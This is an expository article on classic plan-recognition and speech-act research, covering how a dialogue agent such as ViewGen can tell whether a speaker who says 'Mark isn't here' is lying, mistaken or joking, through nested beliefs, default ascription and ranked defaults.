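# How a dialogue agent can tell deception from mistaken belief when it infers a speaker's plans

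## What does a dialogue agent infer when it infers a speaker's plan?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person. Since the late 1970s, one line of artificial intelligence research has treated conversation as a form of planning, in which people speak to achieve a goal and a hearer understands them by working out that goal. Researchers call this plan recognition, or inferring someone's goals, beliefs and intended steps from what they do or say. Early systems assumed that the speaker was cooperative. This assumption becomes a problem when a speaker says something the hearer believes is false, because several different plans could explain the same statement.

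Suppose that David tells a dialogue agent "Mark isn't here", and the agent believes Mark is in the building. David may be lying, in which case he knows that Mark is in the next room and wants the agent to think otherwise, perhaps so that it will stop trying to put a call through. He may be mistaken because he saw Mark leave at noon and missed his return. Or, if Mark is shouting into the telephone loudly enough for the whole floor to hear, "Mark isn't here" is a dry joke meaning that Mark is all too present. An implicature is something that a speaker means beyond or against the literal words and intends the hearer to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the similar case of a truck driver in a blizzard who tells his dispatcher that the weather is lovely. A dispatcher who misses the irony might expect him to arrive on time.

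Each reading calls for a different reply. If David is mistaken, the agent should correct him ("He came back at two"). If he is joking, a correction would miss the point, and the agent should respond to his complaint about the noise. If he is lying, correcting him would reveal that the lie has failed, and he may try a better one. The agent might instead ask why he wants to know who is calling, or rely less on the other things he says.

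### Utterances as planned actions

The idea that speaking is a way of acting comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who says "I do" at the altar is getting married, not reporting on a marriage, and Austin came to think that all utterances perform acts, such as informing, requesting or warning, which are called speech acts. Like other actions, they can go wrong, for instance when the circumstances are wrong or the speaker is insincere. John Searle, who developed Austin's account, listed conditions that each act must meet. For example, a speaker must want something done to request it sincerely, and must believe a claim to assert it sincerely. A state of mind that a speech act conventionally presupposes is a felicity condition.

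Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, put this account into a form a program could use. A planning program represents each action as an operator, which lists the action's preconditions (what must be true before it can take place) and its effects (what it makes true). To reach a goal, the program looks for an operator that has the goal among its effects, then for operators that satisfy that operator's preconditions, and works backward in this way to the present situation. Operators typically describe physical actions, such as moving from one room to another. Cohen and Perrault added operators for speech acts, which mainly change what people believe about each other.

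Let P stand for the proposition that David utters, namely that Mark is not here. The expression bel(X, P) means that X believes P, and goal(X, P) means that X wants P to be true. The agent's own opinion is then bel(Hearer, not(P)). In this notation, Cohen and Perrault divide the work of changing someone's mind between two operators:

| Operator | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inform(David, Hearer, P) | bel(David, P) | bel(Hearer, bel(David, P)) |
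| Convince(David, Hearer, P) | bel(Hearer, bel(David, P)) | bel(Hearer, P) |

David must also want to inform the hearer. ViewGen, a dialogue system from the 1990s, includes goal(David, bel(Hearer, P)) among the conditions of informing.

On this account, informing succeeds as soon as the hearer believes that David believes P. The hearer need not come to believe P, so the agent can understand David and still think that Mark is in the building. Cohen and Perrault admitted that their Convince operator makes persuasion too easy, since a speaker need only appear to believe something to be convincing. They also noticed that a speaker who lies, and then hears the other person agree, could apply the same operator in reverse and become convinced of the lie.

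The first row of the table shows the hearer's difficulty. Whether he is sincere or lying, David wants the hearer to think he believes P, so the intended effect is the same. The two cases differ in whether the precondition holds, which is a fact about David's mind that the hearer cannot determine from his sentence.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A belief about another's belief, such as bel(Hearer, bel(David, P)), is a nested belief. An agent needs nested beliefs to keep its own picture of the world separate from the picture it attributes to David. Perrault, Allen and Cohen argued in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978), an early statement of the approach, that these pictures should consist of what people believe, not what they know. Knowing something implies that it is true, so an agent that could record only what David knows could not represent that David thinks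 Mark is out while the agent thinks he is in, and it could never recognise a mistake.

How deep does the nesting have to go? By Cohen and Perrault's count, a disagreement takes two levels, since the hearer must hold both bel(Hearer, not(P)) and bel(Hearer, bel(David, P)). Lying successfully takes three. David believes not(P), and he also believes that the hearer has taken him at his word:

bel(David, bel(Hearer, bel(David, P)))

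A hearer who believes that David has lied needs a fourth level, because it has to represent David's belief that the lie worked:

bel(Hearer, bel(David, bel(Hearer, bel(David, P))))

Beliefs about another person's beliefs can be nested with no natural limit. Philosophers have argued that face-to-face conversation rests on mutual belief, in which each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Perrault and colleagues reported that a circular data structure can represent this nesting finitely, typically with three levels.

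Goals nest in the same way. The expression goal(David, bel(Hearer, P)) means that David wants the hearer to believe that Mark is out. People usually tell others things because they have a goal of this kind, and anyone who deceives has one too. Much later, Shvo, Klassen and colleagues argued that plan recognition in general needs to cover such "epistemic goals", where the actor is trying to bring about a state of knowledge or belief. They also argued that it needs to model what the observer knows about the actor.

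### From the utterance to the goal

The same words can serve different plans. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, imagines someone asking a robot "Do you have a watch?" If the person has just glanced at a bare wrist, the robot should give the time. If the person is arguing with a friend about which watches robots wear, it should name the brand. If the person and the robot are trapped in a burning room and the person is collecting parts for an escape device, it should say "Yes."

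Between about 1978 and 1980, Philip Cohen, C. Raymond Perrault and James Allen worked out how a program might infer a speaker's plan. In one of their examples, a driver asks "Where's the nearest service station?" and gets the reply "It's closed." The hearer has inferred that the driver wants to use the station and helps by mentioning an obstacle to that plan, even though the reply gives no location.

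Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), set out the inference rules. They obtained them by running the rules of planning backwards. A planner who wants an effect looks for an action that produces it, so an observer who sees the action may guess that the actor wants the effect. Likewise, an observer who sees someone trying to bring about the precondition of an action may guess that the person wants to perform that action. With the two operators in the table, these rules carry the hearer from David's sentence to his purpose:

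1. David has uttered a declarative sentence, so he plausibly wants to inform the hearer that P.
2. The effect of informing is that the hearer believes David believes P. David plausibly wants that: goal(David, bel(Hearer, bel(David, P))).
3. This effect is the precondition of convincing, so David plausibly wants to convince the hearer, and therefore wants what convincing achieves: goal(David, bel(Hearer, P)).
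4. An agent that believes Mark is out will take a message and not ring his desk. David plausibly wants the agent to take a message.

These four steps do not depend on whether David believes P, so an agent that infers only his goals cannot tell whether he is lying or mistaken. It also needs to infer what he believes. If David is being ironic, the chain fails at the second step, because he does not want the hearer to think that he believes P.

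Perrault and Allen stressed that none of the rules guarantees its conclusion. Several usually apply at once, and their program rated the resulting candidate plans for plausibility. It gave a lower rating to a plan whose preconditions were false at the time or whose effects already held. The second heuristic helps explain why "Can you pass the salt?" works as a request. Everyone at the table already knows that the hearer can pass the salt, so a plan to find this out is not very plausible. The first heuristic applies to David's remark. If the hearer already has reason to think that David believes Mark is here, the precondition of sincere informing is false, and the straightforward reading of the remark should become less plausible.

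The program also worked in the other direction, starting with goals it expected people to have. Perrault and Allen tested it as the clerk at a railway information desk, where patrons want only a limited set of things, which made their plans much easier to infer. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, objected that rules of this sort generate "staggering numbers of possible plans", and that the theory itself does not determine which rules to apply or when to stop.

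People seem to infer plans differently. Blaylock describes experiments from the 1970s in which Schmidt and colleagues gave subjects a sequence of someone's actions and asked at intervals what the person was trying to do. The subjects offered a single hypothesis, sketchy if necessary, and replaced it when a later action contradicted it. A listener who reasoned this way and first supposed that David was mistaken would presumably not consider a lie until something else he said or did didn't fit that hypothesis.

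### Recognition with and without the speaker's help

Perrault and Allen describe two ways in which a hearer might reveal a secret after being asked "Can you tell me the secret?" In one, the hearer takes it as a plain question about ability, guesses that the speaker would like to know the secret, and decides to be helpful. In the other, the hearer recognises that the speaker meant them to make this guess, and so treats the question as a request. The speaker meant the hearer to recognise the request only in the second case.

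In *Beyond question answering* (1982, though other researchers usually date it to 1981), Cohen, Perrault and Allen gave two kinds of plan recognition their standard names. In intended recognition, the actor wants the observer to recognise the plan and acts to make that easy. In keyhole recognition, the actor does not intend the plan to be recognised and gives no such help, so the observer watches as if through a keyhole. Blaylock's definition adds that a keyhole actor may be unaware of the observer or may not care.

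Keyhole recognition is harder because the observer must make assumptions that would be safe if the actor were cooperating. Kautz gives the example of someone who gets a gun and then goes to a bank. The person may be planning to rob the bank, or may be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. The observer can infer a robbery only by assuming that its list of possible plans is complete and that both actions belong to one plan.

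McEleney (2006) also notes in *Planning and plan recognition* that an actor who expects to be understood can choose a plan that needs the observer's cooperation. But when the observer has no reason to think the actor knows they are being watched, it should consider only plans the actor could carry out alone.

A third kind of actor tries to stop the observer from recognising the plan. Blaylock mentions this case in a footnote and credits Martha Pollack with the term "actively non-cooperating actor". He adds that very little research had addressed it, which may be why many accounts list only the other two kinds.

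### Deception attempts, lies and mistaken beliefs

A deception attempt is an utterance meant to make the hearer believe something the speaker thinks is false. Whether an utterance qualifies depends on what the speaker believes and wants, not on whether it is true. If David believes Mark is in the next room and says "Mark isn't here" to get the agent to leave, he is attempting to deceive it, even if Mark has since left and the sentence is true.

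A speaker lies by asserting something they believe is false in order to deceive, but there are other ways to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Barb, who is asked whether she is going to a party and answers, "I have to work." If she knows that she does not have to work, she is lying. If she does have to work but knows that she is going to the party anyway, she is misleading without lying. David could do the same by saying "I saw Mark leave at noon" and not mentioning Mark's return. A hearer who checked only whether David believed what he said would miss the deception, because he does believe it.

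Philosophers dispute whether lying requires an intent to deceive. Some hold that a frightened witness is lying when he denies what everyone in court knows he saw, even though he expects nobody to believe him.

A mistaken belief is one that the speaker sincerely holds and the hearer takes to be false. The hearer may be wrong, though. Perhaps Mark really did go home, and the agent's information is out of date. The agent therefore has some reason to check its own belief before correcting David.

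When David lies, his plan does not fit neatly under either intended or keyhole recognition. He wants the agent to recognise the part of his plan that involves telling it Mark is out, because the lie fails otherwise. But he wants to hide his belief that Mark is in and his reason for misleading the agent. The agent has at best keyhole evidence for this hidden part, and such evidence is seldom conclusive. If David also takes care to conceal that evidence, he becomes the kind of actor Pollack describes.

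## How does the agent attribute beliefs to a speaker, and what stops it?

The hearer cannot observe what David believes, so it has to start from an assumption and drop it if the evidence contradicts it. Researchers use the term ascription for attributing a belief or goal to another agent, usually by default in this way. ViewGen, which Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks developed and Wilks later extended with Mark Lee, relies mainly on ascription.

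### Environments inside environments

ViewGen keeps beliefs in "environments", which can be pictured as labelled boxes of propositions. Wilks, Barnden and Wang (1991), in *Your Metaphor or Mine*, describe two kinds. A viewpoint contains what one believer thinks, and the topic environments inside it group those beliefs by subject. The program, which ViewGen calls the System, has its own viewpoint. This might include a topic environment for atoms, with the propositions that atoms are light and that they are small. When the topic is a person, the box can also contain that person's viewpoint. The System's box about John then holds what the System believes about John and, inside a smaller box, what it thinks John believes. The smaller box contains only the System's view of John's beliefs, and John may hold none of them.

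For efficiency, the program normally stores in John's box only those of his beliefs that are worth reporting, often because they conflict with its own, and works out the rest when it needs them in a conversation. It does this mainly by default ascription, the assumption that another person's view of a topic matches one's own unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary. If the System believes that the Earth is round and needs to know what John thinks, it copies the belief into John's box. If the box already contains John's belief that the Earth is flat, that belief blocks the copy.

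The agent should not attribute every belief to others by default. People know how many fillings they have, but they don't expect anyone else to know, except perhaps their dentist. Wilks and colleagues call such beliefs atypical and include technical expertise and secrets among them. ViewGen represents them differently so that the default rule does not apply. Beliefs about Mark's whereabouts fall somewhere between these and common knowledge such as the shape of the Earth. Everyone on his floor may know that he is in, or only the people who have passed his desk since two o'clock.

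The second method is stereotypical ascription. A stereotype is a set of attitudes typical of a class of people. In an example from *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* (Lee and Wilks, 1996), doctors have expert medical knowledge and want to diagnose diseases and cure patients. Once the System believes that John is a doctor, it ascribes this knowledge and these goals to him, again unless it has evidence against them. Stereotypes can also apply to a type of conversation, so the System ascribes the goal of finding something out to someone in an information-seeking dialogue.

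Attributing goals depends on stereotypes more than attributing beliefs does. Lee and Wilks rule out default ascription for goals and intentions, because people drop these once they achieve them and because they vary with a person's role. The agent can't assume that David wants it to connect a call just because it wants to connect one. It must get his goals from a stereotype or from plan recognition.

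ViewGen builds nested beliefs only on demand, so it does not need to fix a depth beforehand. Lee and Wilks report that Lee's earlier study of dialogue corpora found no exchange that required more than two levels of nesting. When people wrongly assumed that they had something in common, they quickly repaired the error with a correction or a repetition. Taylor and Carletta got similar results from the Map Task corpus, a collection of cooperative dialogues. But believing that a speaker has lied takes four levels, and cooperative dialogues are weak evidence of how often deception would require that depth.

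### What an act of informing conveys

ViewGen has 20 types of speech act in four classes: questions, answers, requests and informing. It defines each by its preconditions, which are the act's felicity conditions. Informing has two:

Inform(Speaker, Hearer, P)

- bel(Speaker, P)
- goal(Speaker, bel(Hearer, P))

Unlike Cohen and Perrault's operators, ViewGen's do not list effects, because the program derives them from the preconditions, using one update rule for the speaker and another for the hearer. Lee and Wilks wanted separate rules because earlier models had failed to distinguish the two parties' beliefs, which caused problems whenever one party had a misconception.

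| Party | Update rule | Result when David utters P |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Ascribe to the hearer the belief that each precondition holds | bel(David, bel(Hearer, bel(David, P))) and bel(David, bel(Hearer, goal(David, bel(Hearer, P)))) |
| Hearer | Ascribe each precondition to the speaker | bel(Hearer, bel(David, P)) and bel(Hearer, goal(David, bel(Hearer, P))) |

Both rules are defaults. The hearer's rule also assumes that the speaker is cooperative, and a liar exploits this assumption. The first formula in David's row is the three-level belief that a successful liar has, but an honest David has it too, because he also expects the agent to believe him.

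More specific acts add preconditions. A correction has the two preconditions for informing, and the speaker must also believe that the hearer believes the opposite. If the agent had just said "I'll put the call through to Mark" and David replied "Mark isn't here", the agent could classify his reply as a correction and ascribe a third attitude to him, the belief that the agent thinks Mark is in.

Neither rule yields bel(Hearer, P) itself. As with Cohen and Perrault's operator, informing succeeds once it has conveyed the speaker's state of mind. After speaking, David drops his intention to inform the agent, because he has carried it out, but he keeps the goal of having the agent believe P. Only the agent can bring that about, by a mental act that Lee and Wilks call Accept_belief. It has three preconditions:

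- The hearer believes that the speaker believes P.
- The hearer does not believe not(P).
- The hearer believes that the speaker is trustworthy.

Accept_belief keeps the single precondition of Cohen and Perrault's Convince operator, adds two more, and leaves the hearer to decide whether to accept the belief. Field and Ramsay (2006), in *How to change a person's mind*, likewise separate the effects of a speech act from its consequences. They point out that a speaker can neither know nor observe how an utterance affects the hearer, because that depends on the hearer's beliefs and inferences.

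The agent in the example cannot accept P because it believes that Mark is in the building, but it can still conclude that David believes P. As written, Accept_belief does not let David change the agent's mind, however reliable he is and however old the agent's information is. The agent would first have to give up its own belief for some other reason.

### Finding the plan behind the utterance

ViewGen uses the same planner to decide what to say and to understand what others say. This is a partial-order causal-link planner, which records which step supplies each precondition and orders two steps only when their order matters. Lee and Wilks chose it because it always finds a plan if one exists and never produces an invalid one.

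To understand an utterance, ViewGen collects the goals it could ascribe to the speaker and looks for a plan that includes the utterance and achieves at least one of them. If it finds one, it ascribes the plan's actions and goals to the speaker. Fixing both the utterance and the goal should limit the number of candidates. Kautz worried that rules that reason forward from the utterance alone would produce too many. However, ViewGen will not find a goal that none of its stereotypes includes.

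Suppose that one ascribable goal is for the agent to take a message. The planner can then connect David's remark to that goal in four steps:

1. David informs the agent that P.
2. The agent ascribes to David the belief that P.
3. The agent accepts P.
4. The agent takes a message, because it believes that Mark is out.

ViewGen builds this plan inside its model of David, using the beliefs it has ascribed to him. The third step fails from the agent's own point of view because the agent believes not(P), but David may not know that, and the step works in his environment. The agent can therefore recognise a plan that it knows will not succeed. ViewGen can also nest simulations if necessary, for example by simulating John simulating Mary making a plan.

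ViewGen cannot determine which of David's beliefs a plan will depend on until it has built the plan, so it has to ascribe beliefs as it plans. Lee and Wilks therefore made ascription a plan operator. The operator is slightly stricter than the rule it represents. The rule lets the System ascribe a belief if it has no evidence against doing so, whereas the operator requires the System to believe that the other agent does not hold the opposite belief. If the System knows nothing about David's opinions, it meets the rule's condition but not necessarily the operator's.

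Once ViewGen has inferred the speaker's plan, it compares that plan with the shortest one that would reach the same goal. If the two match, the goal is enough to explain the utterance. If the speaker's plan is longer, ViewGen looks for further goals that would explain the extra steps and ascribes those too. David could have said "Take a message for Mark". Instead he said that Mark is out, which works only if the agent believes him and draws the right conclusion. He may not have wanted to give an order, or he may not have wanted to explain why Mark won't come to the telephone. Only the second would give him a reason to lie, but either would explain the longer plan, so the agent can't determine which applies from the comparison alone.

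### Perrault's default rules

ViewGen's method of attributing beliefs depends heavily on the condition "unless there is contrary evidence". C. Raymond Perrault had already tried to formalize this idea when Lee and Wilks extended the program. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, allows rules with exceptions. A default rule written p ⇒ q means that one may conclude q if p holds and q is consistent with everything else one accepts. Someone who later learns that q is false has to withdraw it.

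Speech acts seem to need default rules. Researchers had looked for one basic effect that every declarative utterance has, from which its other effects would follow. One candidate was that the hearer believes the speaker wants the hearer to believe P, written bel(Hearer, goal(Speaker, bel(Hearer, P))). Appelt and Konolige say in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts* (1988) that one can construct a counterexample to any such effect. Irony is a counterexample to this one, since an ironic speaker does not want the hearer to believe the literal words. In *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse* (1987), Perrault proposed that utterances convey attitudes by default, although "the speaker need not be in the requisite mental state". In his full theory, published in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory* (1990), what the parties believe after an utterance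 depends on what they believed before it, which he thought earlier accounts had neglected.

The theory has two default rules. Without their time indices, they are:

- **Declarative rule:** X utters P ⇒ bel(X, P)
- **Belief-transfer rule:** bel(X, bel(Y, P)) ⇒ bel(X, P)

Under the first rule, people believe what they say. Under the second, anyone who thinks another person believes something comes to believe it too. A further provision lets both rules apply within an agent's beliefs, so the hearer and the speaker can use them to reason about each other. The remaining axioms, which have no exceptions, are that agents remember what they believed a moment ago, continue to believe it, and know about any action they observe.

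A hearer with no opinion about Mark observes David uttering P, so it believes that he uttered P. It applies the declarative rule inside its own beliefs and concludes that David believes P. The belief-transfer rule then gives bel(Hearer, P).

If David is lying and the hearer does not realise it, the hearer ends up with the same beliefs as it would after a true report, because it reasons from the same utterance and the same prior beliefs. David also ends up with the same beliefs about what he and the hearer mutually believe. The one difference is that he still does not believe P. He remembers believing not(P) and continues to believe it, which blocks the belief-transfer rule in his own case. Cohen and Perrault's operators lacked this safeguard.

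The agent in the running example already believes not(P), and by the same axioms it keeps that belief. It can still conclude that David believes P, but it cannot come to believe P itself. If the agent has no earlier evidence about David's opinion, it has nothing to block the declarative rule, so Perrault's rules lead it to treat him as mistaken even if he is lying.

*Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* later used similar rules to explain how a hearer can reject an assertion without saying no. One default is that a hearer comes to believe what a speaker asserts, and another is that old beliefs persist. Suppose the agent answers David with "I thought he came back at two", mentioning a past belief that contradicts P. The two defaults then conflict, so David can infer that the agent has not accepted what he said.

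### Convincing oneself by speaking

Appelt and Konolige noticed that Perrault had protected the liar but not the speaker who has no opinion. Suppose that David has no idea where Mark is and says "Mark isn't here" only to end the conversation. Following the rules on the hearer's behalf, he concludes that the agent now believes P. He can then apply the belief-transfer rule to that conclusion:

bel(David, bel(Hearer, P)) ⇒ bel(David, P)

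David would need a belief inconsistent with P to block this step. The liar had one, not(P). If David has no opinion, he remembers only that he did not believe P a moment ago, which is consistent with believing it now. So he becomes convinced that Mark is out because he said so himself.

The obvious remedy, a rule that ignorance persists just as beliefs do, would stop hearers from learning anything from an assertion, because they are usually ignorant of what they are about to be told. Perrault could instead have given his defaults more complicated exceptions, but then they would no longer be "normal" defaults, the simple kind that guarantees a theory at least one consistent set of conclusions.

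Wilks and colleagues made the same complaint about ignorance and wrote that ViewGen avoids the problem. In ViewGen, acceptance is not automatic and requires a belief that the other party is trustworthy. But Lee and Wilks's Accept_belief operator does not wholly rule out the problem. If David has no opinion about P, hears a trustworthy agent reply "Oh, he's out, then", and concludes that the agent believes P, he meets all three preconditions for accepting P himself. The operator does not check whether the agent got its belief from him.

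Appelt and Konolige had two further objections. Because beliefs always persist in Perrault's theory, a hearer who starts out believing not(P) can never change its mind, while real hearers sometimes do and sometimes suspend judgement. The belief-transfer rule is also impractical for a program. To determine whether X believes P, a program working backward must check whether X believes that Y believes P. That is also a question about X's beliefs, so the rule applies again, without end. A program working forward would derive a belief from everything that X thinks anyone else believes, most of it irrelevant.

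### Ranking the evidence

Appelt and Konolige proposed fixing this by ranking defaults, so that the stronger one wins when two conflict. They used hierarchic autoepistemic logic, which Konolige had developed. An autoepistemic logic can express what a reasoner does and does not believe, and the hierarchic version divides the reasoner's information into a series of subtheories. Each subtheory inherits the conclusions of those below it, and its rules can depend on whether a given statement is missing from those conclusions.

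Their example is a penguin. The lowest subtheory contains the facts that the animal is a penguin and a bird. The next one up contains the rule that penguins do not fly, unless the level below indicates that this one does. Above that is the rule that birds fly, unless a lower level indicates otherwise. The penguin rule applies first and blocks the bird rule, so stronger evidence and more specific defaults belong lower down.

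For speech acts, the lowest subtheory contains the strongest evidence about what the speaker and hearer believe and want. If the hearer knows that the speaker is lying, that knowledge goes here. The default effects of the utterance go one level up. By default, both parties believe P after the utterance, but Appelt and Konolige gave the speaker and the hearer different exceptions.

Only evidence at the lowest level that the speaker does not believe P can block the speaker's default. This exception is meant to ensure that speaking never changes the speaker's own opinion of what he says. When David has no opinion about Mark's whereabouts, the lowest subtheory includes the fact that he does not believe P after speaking. That fact blocks the default, so David does not convince himself. The hearer has no such evidence and still comes to believe P.

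Any of three kinds of evidence stops the hearer from believing P:

- evidence that P conflicts with the hearer's own beliefs;
- evidence that the hearer thinks the speaker does not believe P, as when the hearer knows that the speaker is lying;
- evidence that the hearer thinks the speaker did not intend the utterance to make it believe P, as when someone is only testing a microphone.

These conditions overlap with those of Accept_belief, but ViewGen's hearer must believe that the speaker is trustworthy, whereas Appelt and Konolige's hearer needs only to lack evidence of insincerity. Appelt and Konolige's hearer would therefore believe a first-time caller, while ViewGen's might not. The condition about intention has no counterpart in Accept_belief. It could also cover an ironic speaker, although Appelt and Konolige mention only the microphone case.

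Ranking also lets the agent revise its beliefs. If the agent saw Mark at his desk ten seconds ago, its belief that he is in belongs at the lowest level, where it blocks David's assertion. If it is relying on a staff rota from this morning, the belief belongs above the level of the utterance, so that David's remark overrides it. Appelt and Konolige deliberately left these choices open, offering a framework that could accommodate many strategies for revising beliefs. They implemented the theory in GENESYS, a system for planning utterances. They also extended the theory to beliefs about beliefs by adding a level for each further round of reflection, on the simplifying assumption that everyone reasons in the same way.

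Other researchers adopted the approach or tried to replace it. *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues* applies Konolige's logic to the Map Task, where participants can assume that every landmark appears on both maps unless they know otherwise. The assumption holds at every level of nested belief where nothing blocks it. Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig, Longin and colleagues (1998), in *Belief reconstruction in cooperative dialogues*, abandoned defaults. They associated each agent, speech act and statement with a set of topics, which let them express what an agent is competent to speak about and which beliefs a speech act leaves unchanged. This addresses a weakness of the belief-transfer rule, which treats everyone as equally credible on every subject. But they designed their system for cooperative dialogue, and checking a speaker's competence does not protect against a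 liar who knows the subject well. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) models a hearer's resistance to new information as a measurable quantity, and the model predicted how participants in a collaborative task updated their beliefs.

The agent believes that Mark is in, so by default ascription it may already have assumed that David believes this too. When David then says that Mark is out, that assumption conflicts with the default that speakers believe what they say. ViewGen's published rules do not rank the assumption against this default. If the assumption counts as contrary evidence, the agent won't conclude that David believes what he said, and he will look like a liar merely because he disagrees with the agent. Appelt and Konolige's scheme lets a designer avoid this by placing the assumption at a level above the utterance, where it is too weak to block the ascription, and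 keeping the lowest level for real evidence about David's opinion, such as the agent having seen him talking to Mark a minute earlier.

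## Which beliefs about the speaker separate a deception attempt from a mistake?

David's remark "Mark isn't here" conflicts with the agent's belief that Mark is in the building. If the agent already believes that David knows Mark is in, the remark also conflicts with its beliefs about David. In Lee and Wilks's treatment of false statements in ViewGen, this second conflict indicates deception, and a remark that conflicts only with the agent's beliefs about the world indicates a mistake.

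### Two standard cases

Lee and Wilks work through the example "Mark isn't here" twice. Both times, David tells the agent that Mark isn't here (P), but the agent believes that he is (not(P)). The two cases differ only in what the agent believed about David before he spoke.

In the deception case, the agent starts with two beliefs:

- bel(Hearer, not(P))
- bel(Hearer, bel(David, not(P)))

The agent might believe that David thinks Mark is in because it has just heard David, over the open line, asking Mark to keep his voice down. When David speaks to the agent, it tries to ascribe to him the two preconditions of informing. It cannot ascribe bel(David, P), because it already believes that David thinks Mark is in, which counts as contrary evidence. It has no evidence against the other precondition, so it ascribes goal(David, bel(Hearer, P)). The agent now thinks David wants it to believe something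 he does not believe himself.

ViewGen then applies a further rule, which deals with the pretence. For every condition of the speech act that the speaker has communicated fraudulently, the hearer ascribes to the speaker the goal of making the hearer believe that the condition holds. The only such condition here is David's belief in P, so the agent adds:

goal(David, bel(Hearer, bel(David, P)))

David wants the agent to think he believes that Mark is out. An honest David would want this too, but the agent would not need a special rule to make sense of his remark, because it could ascribe the belief to him.

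The agent applies the rule to each condition separately. If David's remark is a correction, the agent can still ascribe to him the extra condition that he thinks the agent believes Mark is in, and treat only his belief in P as a pretence.

In the mistake case, the agent starts with these beliefs:

- bel(Hearer, not(P))
- bel(Hearer, bel(David, P))

If David mentioned earlier that Mark had gone home, the agent can ascribe both preconditions to him. The deception rule does not apply because David has not pretended anything. The agent keeps its belief that Mark is in and concludes that David is mistaken.

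Both cases are easy because the agent already knew what David believed and only had to compare his remark with that belief. The method therefore depends on the accuracy of the agent's earlier information about David, which can go out of date. Suppose David spoke to Mark at one o'clock, and half an hour later a colleague told David that Mark had left. If David now says that Mark is out, he is sincere. An agent that knows only about the one o'clock conversation would take him for a liar, because ViewGen's published rules do not consider how old the contrary evidence is.

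### From the deceptive goal to a further goal

David presumably has some use for the agent's false belief. To find it, ViewGen looks for a plan in which the deceptive goal is a step toward something else he might want, such as having the agent take a message. The steps are the same as in an honest speaker's plan, but David's environment now contains not(P), so the plan depends on the agent not finding out that he believes not(P).

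The agent knows that this plan will fail, because it does not meet the conditions for accepting P. To understand why David would try it, the agent has to suppose that he is wrong about the agent's state of mind:

| Condition for accepting P | The agent's actual state | What David must expect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes that David believes P | It believes that he believes not(P) | His remark will convince it that he believes P |
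| The agent does not believe not(P) | It believes not(P) | It has no firm view about Mark |
| The agent believes that David is trustworthy | It has reason to doubt this | It trusts him |

Lee and Wilks therefore have the agent assume that David believes the deception will succeed. Without this assumption, default ascription in ViewGen would rule out the plan. Lee and Wilks note that other people plausibly make default ascriptions too, so a simulated David who believes that Mark is in would assume that the agent also believes it. He would then expect the agent to reject P, and the planner would find no reason for him to lie.

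*Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) offers one way to fill this gap. It adapts ViewGen's approach for a framework that represents several kinds of deceptive speech, and it mentions that a typical liar may think the hearer doesn't know whether the statement is true. If the agent adds this belief to its model of David, it no longer assumes by default that he thinks the agent agrees with him, and his plan makes sense again.

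Some liars know that the hearer disagrees, and lie to change the hearer's mind. When David hears "I'll put the call through to Mark", he learns that the agent thinks Mark is in. ViewGen's acceptance operator does not let a hearer accept a statement that it disbelieves, so the planner cannot find a plan in which David's lie works. Lying is still an obvious thing for David to try, since the agent might decide that its information was out of date.

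### Nine combinations of belief

The standard cases cover two of the nine combinations of the agent's own view of P and its prior view of David's opinion. Lee and Wilks discuss only an agent that thinks P is false, but ViewGen's general rules suggest how to handle the other combinations.

| Agent's own view | It thinks David believes P | It thinks David believes not(P) | It has no belief about David's opinion |
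|---|---|---|---|
| P is false | Mistaken belief | Deception attempt | **Undecided:** mistake, deception or implicature |
| P is true | Sincere and correct | **Insincere but true:** outside Lee and Wilks's definition | Presumed sincere |
| No view of P | Sincere, and the agent may accept P if it trusts David | Insincere, and the agent should not accept P | Presumed sincere, and the agent may accept P if it trusts David |

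If David were being ironic, the agent would also classify his statement as a deception attempt, because it knows that he does not believe what he said. To tell irony from a lie, the agent needs a further belief about what David expects it to know.

The running example began in the undecided cell. The agent believes that Mark is in and has no information about what David thinks. Lee and Wilks call this the more common situation and say that, without more information, the hearer cannot correctly guess whether the speaker is deceptive or mistaken.

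A definition of trust shows what kind of information would help. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, describe a strict definition that another researcher, Liau, had proposed. On this definition, an agent that trusts David about P believes two things:

- **Honesty:** if David says P, he believes P.
- **Capability:** if David believes P, then P is true.

An agent that believed David to be both honest and capable would have to conclude from his remark that Mark is out. If it is sure that Mark is in, it must decide either that David did not believe what he said, and so was not honest, or that he was wrong, and so was not capable. It can compare how good its reasons were for believing in his honesty and in his capability. If David has never misled it but works on another floor, a mistake seems more likely. If he sits beside Mark and has invented excuses for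 him before, a lie seems more likely. Neither conclusion is certain, and Liau considered this definition of trust so strict that he used a weaker one in his own logic.

Lee and Wilks define deception as intentionally communicating a false proposition, which leaves out insincere statements that happen to be true. Suppose David believes Mark is in the next room but says Mark is out, and the agent has just watched Mark drive away. By their definition, David has not deceived anyone, because his statement is true. The deception rule would still work here unchanged, since it depends on the agent's beliefs about David and not on whether the statement is true.

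Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, call such a statement an "erroneous lie". Their example is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, refuses to betray his comrade Ramon. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. He first tells his interrogators that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. When they press him again, he says Ramon is in the cemetery. Pablo thinks this is false too, but Ramon happens to be hiding there, and the interrogators capture and kill him.

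Interrogators who judged Pablo only by what they found in the cemetery would think he had told the truth. The agent could make the same error with David if it checked only whether Mark was out, and might trust David more as a result. Icard and colleagues avoid this error by comparing each statement with both the speaker's beliefs and the facts. Their program has access to both, but a hearer has only its own opinion of the facts and its guess about the speaker's beliefs.

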